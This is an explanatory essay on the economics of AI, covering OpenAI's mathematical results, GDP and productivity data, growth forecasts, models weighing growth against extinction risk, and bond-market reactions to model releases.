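How OpenAI's models work through problems helps explain the speed. In October the company released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had tried about 4,000, so it had results to release for roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. For comparison, Active Site's one laboratory trial with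 153 novices cost $1.9 million.

A method that fails ten times out of eleven is only practical if people can spot the failures with little effort. In mathematics they often can. Researchers can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof of this kind. People still have to confirm that the formal version states the original problem, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument. For the open problems in *FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI writes programs to check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a 668 by 668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a computer can check one in under a second.

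Medicine has no such program. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check what a protein does, scientists have to make it and test it in a living system. A drug can pass every test on a computer and still fail in its third clinical trial. Fast checking also helps with training, because a developer can reward a model for each correct proof within hours but may have to wait years to learn whether a drug worked. The 32 problems are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in fields where it can test its own answers, which probably include much of programming, but weak evidence of what it can do about dementia.

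Solving a famous problem also may not make anyone richer soon. One of OpenAI's results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The number of steps in the usual method grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the amount of data. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. Even for a billion data points, that factor alone would save less than a trillionth of the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them would eventually find some.

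### Building data centres and using them

Building data centres for AI can raise economic growth before anyone uses them, because their construction counts towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. AI's supporters promise a different gain, which is that people who use AI will increase their labour productivity, or output per hour of work.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. AI construction was clearly part of the latest rise. The government's first estimate for the quarter,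 reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), showed investment growing at an annual rate of 37.4% in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country makes itself. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that imports of chips and similar goods held back growth in the third quarter. Rainey also thinks data centres squeezed out home building, which fell by 3.3%, and this would make the net boost from AI smaller still. Wiseman attributes the fall to high mortgage rates instead.

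The official accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis add up four categories: information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). These categories include plenty of spending unrelated to AI. An economist interviewed by Fortune (2026) calculated that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025. For the fourth quarter, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) attributes about a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year, or roughly 0.4 points, to AI investment.

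Spending on data centres directly adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend $750 billion this year and the same amount next year, the second year's spending keeps GDP at its new level but adds nothing to growth. Any growth after that has to come from how people use the data centres.

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The agency first estimated 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

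It is hard to know how much of this comes from AI. The better period begins three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes a pandemic that changed which jobs people did. AI use is also still uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. A third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Only 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, and they account for over half of all the hours saved.

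### Why growth forecasts differ so much

A simple way to forecast the gain from AI is to multiply two numbers. If AI affects tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, and makes those tasks cheaper by an average fraction *c*, then

total gain ≈ *s* × *c*

Suppose a firm spends $100, including $20 on writing reports (*s* = 20%), and AI cuts the cost of the reports by 30% (*c* = 30%). The firm saves $6, or 6% of its costs. The same calculation works for a whole economy, as long as *s* counts only tasks for which people actually use AI, and *c* allows for the cost of the AI and of checking its work.

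In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used a task-based method to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, as Wachter and Wachter report. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and equipment don't explain. The first row below shows one pair of inputs that gives his result, but all the inputs below are illustrations, not his own.

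| Share of costs affected | Average saving | Total gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

Even if AI did 5% of the work for free, the total gain would be only 5%. Much of the disagreement between low and high forecasts is therefore about how many tasks AI will take on within ten years. AI models can now do much more than they could in 2024.

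The survey by Lazer and colleagues allows a rough check of Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7% gain over a decade. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and another 24% save at least one, the average over all workers is at least 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pay makes up about 53% of the value of output, so the saving is worth about 1.3% of output, already nearly twice Acemoglu's forecast. This estimate may well be too high, since these are again people's own estimates and somebody who finishes an hour early doesn't necessarily produce anything in that hour, but 0.7% now looks low.

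The multiplication also leaves out everything AI might add besides making today's tasks cheaper, most importantly, perhaps, faster science. A cost saving raises output once, but a faster flow of discoveries could raise the growth rate itself. If growth rose from 2% to 3% a year, the economy would be about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. Codreanu and colleagues call a technology that speeds up discovery in this way an "Invention of a Method of Invention". High growth forecasts usually depend on AI being such a technology.

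The bottlenecks that scientists report are a reason to doubt the highest of these forecasts. Suppose AI did half of all tasks instantly and for free, but every product still needed the other half, done at the old speed. The economy could produce at most twice as much with the same people and machines. That would be an enormous gain, but growth would then stall until AI could do the remaining tasks too.

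### What companies' spending implies

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the companies' capital expenditure. This lets them avoid guessing which tasks AI will affect.

They add up the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, in billions of dollars:

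| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it, the companies must have owned about $620 billion worth. In the model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar only just earns its cost, so if productivity rises *m*-fold, the company wants *m* times as much equipment. Between 2024 and 2027 the five companies would then have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand to the new level, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

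2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*]

The left-hand side is the total spending over those four years, and the solution is *m* ≈ 2.7. The companies are spending as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

The AI sector made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so even this large jump adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter reach higher figures by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

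| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, so the two larger figures show what would follow from more breakthroughs and are not evidence that any are coming. They use share prices to estimate a 4% chance of another jump in each year after 2030. S&P 500 companies pay dividends of about 1% of their share price. If investors want a return of 8% after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The 7% probably overstates the growth they expect, because companies also return money by buying back their own shares. If buybacks were as large as dividends, the same calculation would give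 about 6%.

Some AI executives expect more than the highest of these scenarios. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year. That would add about $52 trillion a year, well over the roughly $31.5 trillion the American economy now produces. Reaching that level would take three more jumps in the model.

The factor of 2.7 relies on an estimate of spending in 2027, a year for which no company has published a forecast, but if spending stayed at its 2026 level, *m* would still be about 2.4. Whether the companies are right matters far more. Wachter and Wachter say that their method shows how large a jump managers believe has happened, but can't establish whether it has. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need, and the same calculation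 applied to their spending would have pointed to a boom in productivity.

Competition could lead companies to overbuild even if they are right about the technology, because each may build enough to serve the large share of the market it hopes to win. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get jumps from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This makes it less likely that competition alone explains the spending, but the companies could still all be wrong about AI. The result could also err in the other direction, because cautious managers or a company protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justified. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* also lists market power among the assumptions the result depends on.

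Official productivity figures can't yet show how much AI is adding to growth. With no further jumps, AI would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, which is no more than the difference between this business cycle and the last. With two further jumps, it would add over 8 points a year, which would be clearly visible in the figures.

The companies' own revenue may be an earlier sign. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a 15% return on AI equipment. Because the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, it has to earn 40% of its value annually, after running costs. If productivity has risen 2.7-fold, the five companies should end up with almost $1.7 trillion of equipment, and customers would have to pay them about $670 billion a year more than the equipment costs to run.

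## Economic models that weigh growth and longer lives against extinction

The growth forecasts above don't account for the chance that AI kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones included both growth and extinction in one calculation. He asks how much danger a given gain would justify, not how dangerous AI is. The answer depends on how people value extra money compared with staying alive.

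### How long to run a dangerous AI

To compare money with survival, Jones needs a dollar value for life. Economists usually infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use about that figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million works out to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

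Jones then imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, with a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. He says he made up the figure for the risk. If people run the AI for *T* years, with growth *g* and yearly risk *δ*, then

consumption = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*δT*)

To keep things simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

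One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. At today's value of life, that chance is worth 6% of consumption, so running the AI is a good deal. It becomes a worse deal as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose. They should stop when

*v* = *g* / *δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

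How soon that happens depends on the shape of utility, the well-being that people get from what they consume. Utility rises more and more slowly with consumption, and economists describe how sharply it flattens with a number, γ. If γ is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount and there is no upper limit. If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. Jones gets very different answers for the two cases:

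| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below today's value of life, so people should never start using AI, whichever of these values γ has. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none. Experts' estimates of P(doom) differ by far more than a factor of two, so the model can't settle whether to go ahead.

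### A simpler version of the trade-off

The reasoning is easier to follow with a single gamble. Let a year of life at today's consumption be worth 6 units and death be worth 0. AI causes extinction with probability *p*, and otherwise makes life better. The gamble is acceptable if

(1 − *p*) × new value ≥ 6

Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. Logarithmic utility is then 6 + ln *c*, and utility with γ = 2 is 7 − 1/*c*. Both equal 6 today. If consumption rises tenfold, logarithmic utility rises to 8.3 and utility with γ = 2 rises to 6.9, so *p* can be as high as 28% in the first case and 13% in the second.

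| What survivors gain | Highest acceptable *p* with 6 + ln *c* | Highest acceptable *p* with 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% |
| A hundred times the consumption | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited consumption | anything below 100% | 14% |
| Lives twice as long, same consumption | 50% | 50% |

With the second formula, unlimited wealth adds at most one unit to the six that people already have, while a second lifetime as good as the first adds six more. Without discounting, doubling the length of life therefore justifies a 50% risk of extinction, whatever the shape of the utility function. This is why promised cures count for more than promised wealth, and why Amodei's hope that people might live to about 150 matters more here than any of his figures for economic growth.

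Economists disagree about which formula is closer to the truth. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it would justify almost certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. However, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* to studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. These imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.5, tenfold consumption would justify a risk of 42%. I would not put much weight on this

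 evidence for gains this large, since the studies compare ordinary incomes and small dangers.

Jones's second model is more realistic because the economy also grows without AI, by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year. AI brings a one-off risk of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
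|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, greater wealth justifies less extinction risk than it does in the single gamble, because people would become much richer even without AI. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but it justifies an extinction risk of much less than 50% because the model gives less weight to distant years.

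### Who takes the gamble, and when

The single gamble leaves out future generations. Counting them can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would prevent future lives. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

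The gains would also be unequal. Under the formula 7 − 1/*c*, someone who consumes half of today's average could accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes ten times the average could accept only 1.3%. Someone who gains nothing should accept no risk. An average obscures these differences. The formula also describes a person gambling with their own life, but a frontier lab that took the gamble would be risking the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

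Accepting a gamble may be better than refusing it forever but worse than waiting. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and AI would raise consumption tenfold but carries a 10% risk of extinction. With the utility formula 7 − 1/*c*, refusing forever gives 240 units (40 × 6), and accepting now gives 248 (0.9 × 40 × 6.9). If ten years of safety research would halve the risk, waiting gives 257 (ten years at 6, then a 95% chance of 30 years at 6.9). Waiting is better than accepting now if it reduces the risk below about 9%. With logarithmic utility, the risk would have to fall to about 4%. Waiting is also less attractive if AI would cure diseases, because some people would die before the cures arrived.

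*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a delay in more detail. A frontier lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it. Gan's alternative is to do only safety research at first, and then develop the models at the original pace. The lab's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep that pace, and can use the rest for more safety research.

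Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything in the first two years. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also represents rival developers only as a limit on how long the lab can delay, so the model can't show how they would respond.

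### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person.

The best amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones repeated the calculation with 10 million random combinations of assumptions and got an average of 8.1% of GDP. For the United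 States, that would be about $2.6 trillion a year, more than three times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. These calculations don't count future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes.

But in a third of Jones's combinations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk, so the 8.1% depends heavily on a guess. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposed safety measures would affect development too.

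Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should spend far more, but questions whether people value avoiding extinction as the sum of individual lives. She tests this using US spending on asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, the country spent $3 billion to reduce the chance of losing its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the same period. The low spending doesn't prove that voters care less about extinction, because they may misjudge tiny probabilities. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because a defence against extinction protects everyone.

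### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

Daron Acemoglu, whose low growth forecast appears in the previous section, has also studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some industries that use it cannot switch back.

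An industry should therefore adopt only when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. Suppose adoption would add $10 billion a year. People think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The industry would then have a 50% chance of getting stuck, at a cost of $1,500 billion. The expected loss is

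0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 × $1,500 billion = $15 billion a year

so the industry should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. If the possible damage hasn't changed, the expected loss is now $6 billion, and the industry should adopt. Across the economy, the safest industries should go first and the others should follow at an increasing pace.

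Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible loss grows along with the benefits. Much of the benefit of a fast-improving technology also lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that people learn about the technology's risks just as quickly whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That seems right for some dangers, such as disinformation, but people learn much less by waiting if a flaw only appears once millions depend on a system. The model also fits partial disasters better than extinction. Keeping hospitals and banks on older software helps if AI disrupts the industries that use it,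 but not if a single laboratory loses control of a system that can kill everyone.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of the investment fund Situational Awareness, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress may make humanity safer. Their first reason is that it would shorten dangerous periods. If a stage of technology carries a 1% risk of extinction each year and lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the stage to ten years and reduce the total risk to just under 10%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes extinction certain.

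The second reason is that people can afford more safety as they get richer. At first they accept new dangers because they badly want the extra consumption. Later an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on protection. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

In a simulation that starts with a yearly risk of 0.1%, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a 65% chance that humanity survives in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They also have to assume that γ is above 1, and use 1.5. At 1 or below, people continue to value extra consumption so highly that they never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The low values that Lashkari cites would therefore undermine the argument.

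The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. If each new model carries a risk at the moment a lab creates it, creating the same models sooner doesn't reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that in such cases faster progress can leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Their main result also concerns faster progress in all technology at once, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI is safe if defences against it don't speed up too. In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they say the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

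Perhaps the most serious objection is that governments may not spend money on safety even when they can afford to. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that fear of losing to a rival can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that poor coordination could keep the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume good policy for much of their argument and say that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

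### Why shareholders may accept more risk than society

In most of these models, a planner weighs everybody's gains and losses. Shareholders have a reason to weigh them differently, because if their company causes more damage than it can pay for, the law limits their losses to what they invested.

Suppose a frontier lab is worth $1 trillion and can release a model that will either double the lab's value or cause a disaster. The disaster would make the lab worthless and cost other people $50 trillion. Shareholders who care only about their expected return would accept up to a 50% risk of disaster, because they stand to gain or lose $1 trillion either way. If nobody else benefits from the model, society should accept a risk of less than 2%, because it would risk $51 trillion to gain $1 trillion. Legal liability wouldn't close this gap, because the lab couldn't pay more than it owns.

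But customers may gain far more from a new technology than its makers do, and shareholders also ignore those gains. If the model were worth $10 trillion to customers, society should accept a risk of up to about 18%. Shareholders would still accept too much risk, but the excess would be much smaller. If customers stood to gain more than $50 trillion, shareholders would be too cautious.

Extinction is different because shareholders would die too. If γ is 2, wealthy shareholders should be especially careful, since more money adds little to their lives. But stopping one lab may hardly reduce the danger if its rivals carry on. A shareholder could want all the labs to stop and still want their own to continue as long as the others do. High share prices are therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everybody else.

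Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. In the model, a separate tax for each industry could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they could ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research.

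## Bond prices: do investors expect AI to transform the economy or end it?

Share prices depend on both how much people expect a company to earn and how much they expect to value money by the time they receive it, and these are hard to separate. The United States Treasury owes its lenders the same payments whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, so the price of its long-term bonds depends mainly on how much people want money in the distant future rather than now. They would want that future money less if they expected AI to make them rich, because they would need it less, or if they expected AI to kill them, because they couldn't use it.

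Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years and nothing before then. A buyer who pays $55 for it earns about 2% a year. This annual return is the bond's yield, and it rises when the price falls. At a price of $49, the yield would be about 2.4%. Investors usually measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. To learn how people value the future, economists prefer real yields, which leave out inflation. They can get these from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

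### Why wealth and extinction both raise yields

Economists often work out the real interest rate by asking what return would make a typical person indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. If consumption growth follows a bell curve, the answer is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

where

- *r* is the real interest rate
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting
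- *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction
- *γ* is how sharply utility flattens as people get richer, as in Jones's trade-off between growth and survival
- *g* is the expected yearly growth of the logarithm of consumption, which is close to ordinary percentage growth when growth is slow
- *σ* is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how uncertain people are about it.

If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive next year to collect a debt, lenders want an extra 1% in interest. Expected growth also raises interest rates, because a dollar next year matters less to people who expect to be richer by then. They save less, so borrowers have to offer more. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people who fear a bad year save for it.

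Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied this reasoning to AI. The letters EMH stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those years, or markets were badly wrong. In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they give an example with *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year implies 31%. (Converting 30% growth to logarithms gives 27% instead, which would still be unheard of.)

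Interest rates might not rise before a boom if uncertainty about growth also increased. Suppose *γ* = 2 and AI raises expected growth by one percentage point, which adds two points to the interest rate. If people also become much less sure about growth, so that *σ* rises from 2% to 10%, the last term takes off a further 1.9 points and the rate hardly moves.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates, but the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers them. With *γ* = 2, a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate by one point. A 1% yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves lowers it by about three points, provided the government still pays its debts, because survivors would value extra money much more. Somebody who takes Amodei's fear of an engineered plague seriously might therefore buy Treasury bonds, but expecting extinction gives no reason to buy them.

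Chow and colleagues also list cases in which a boom would not raise interest rates. People might care only about how much they have compared with others, so growth for everybody would leave them as keen to save as before. AI might also bring new products that people want so much that extra money stays valuable even as they get richer. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

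### What happened in other countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years. Where inflation-protected bonds existed, each extra percentage point of forecast GDP growth over the next decade was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. When growth forecasts changed by one point, interest rates moved in the same direction by about half a point on average. This suggests that *γ* is closer to a half than to 1 or 2. Even at a half, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to the interest rate.

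Interest rates are linked to growth forecasts, but changes in the forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The estimate also relies on a pattern from far smaller changes in expected growth, and nobody has observed how rates respond to an expected growth rate of 30%.

There is less evidence about extinction. Chow and colleagues use studies of people who learned that they would live longer or shorter lives than they had expected. When a new AIDS treatment became available in parts of Malawi, people there saved more. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found that people saved less where more of them feared nuclear war. These studies support the idea that people save less when they expect to die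 sooner. But someone who expects to die early can still leave money to their children, which nobody could do if humanity went extinct.

### What the level of yields can rule out

In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that markets did not expect growth of 30% a year any time soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

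The rough calculation in the table shows what we can learn from yields. It uses the bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, and assumes a real yield of 2% without AI, as in the example above.

| What investors believe | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 2.35% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, starting in 20 years | 2.3% |
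| 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 4.3% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth, starting in 20 years | 4.1% |
| Certainty of 30% growth, starting in 20 years | about 11% |

Extinction and explosive growth have nearly the same effect on yields because the bond would be almost worthless either way. The effect is also surprisingly small. A bond with a 10% chance of becoming worthless should sell for 10% less, which over 30 years adds only about 35 basis points a year to the return. The median P(doom) in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% over a hundred years. If all of that were a risk of extinction, it would add about five basis points, and Treasury yields often move by that much in a day.

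If 2% were the normal level, a yield of 2.75% would fit about a one-in-five chance of either extreme. But nobody knows the normal level, which also depends on government borrowing, monetary policy and the age of the population. Bond prices in early 2026 were therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth within 20 years, but they did little to rule out an ordinary P(doom) of 5% or 10%.

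Investors with strong beliefs have a reason to act on them. If the yield on the 30-year bond rises by one point, its price falls by about a quarter, so anyone who foresaw the rise could make a lot of money by betting against the bond. They could profit once other investors started to worry, without waiting for extinction. However, the American government's debt has a market value of about $32 trillion, so a few convinced people can't move its price much for long.

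### Yields around 30 model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks are easier to interpret than their level, because most slow influences stay roughly the same. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, last revised July 2026) uses an event study, which compares price changes around a dated event with the changes one would expect without it. The events were 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

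Yields fell after the release of a better model, by an average of more than ten basis points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on TIPS and corporate bonds fell too. If a better model made investors expect a boom or extinction, yields should have risen.

The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some information leaks early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But two or three weeks is a long time for a leak, and it leaves more room for other news to have caused the drop.

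Labs released models so often in 2025 that every trading day was within six weeks of a release. For instance, 20 February fell just after xAI released Grok 3 and just before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. This assumes that every release has the same pattern of effects and that the effects add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

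They then checked in two ways whether chance could explain the falls. In a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each year, and counted how often the results were as extreme. In a time-shift test, they kept the real spacing between releases but moved the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

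Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from the website Metaculus, where people predict when a system will first meet a demanding definition of general AI. The median forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

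| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 (fewer in time-shift test) | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

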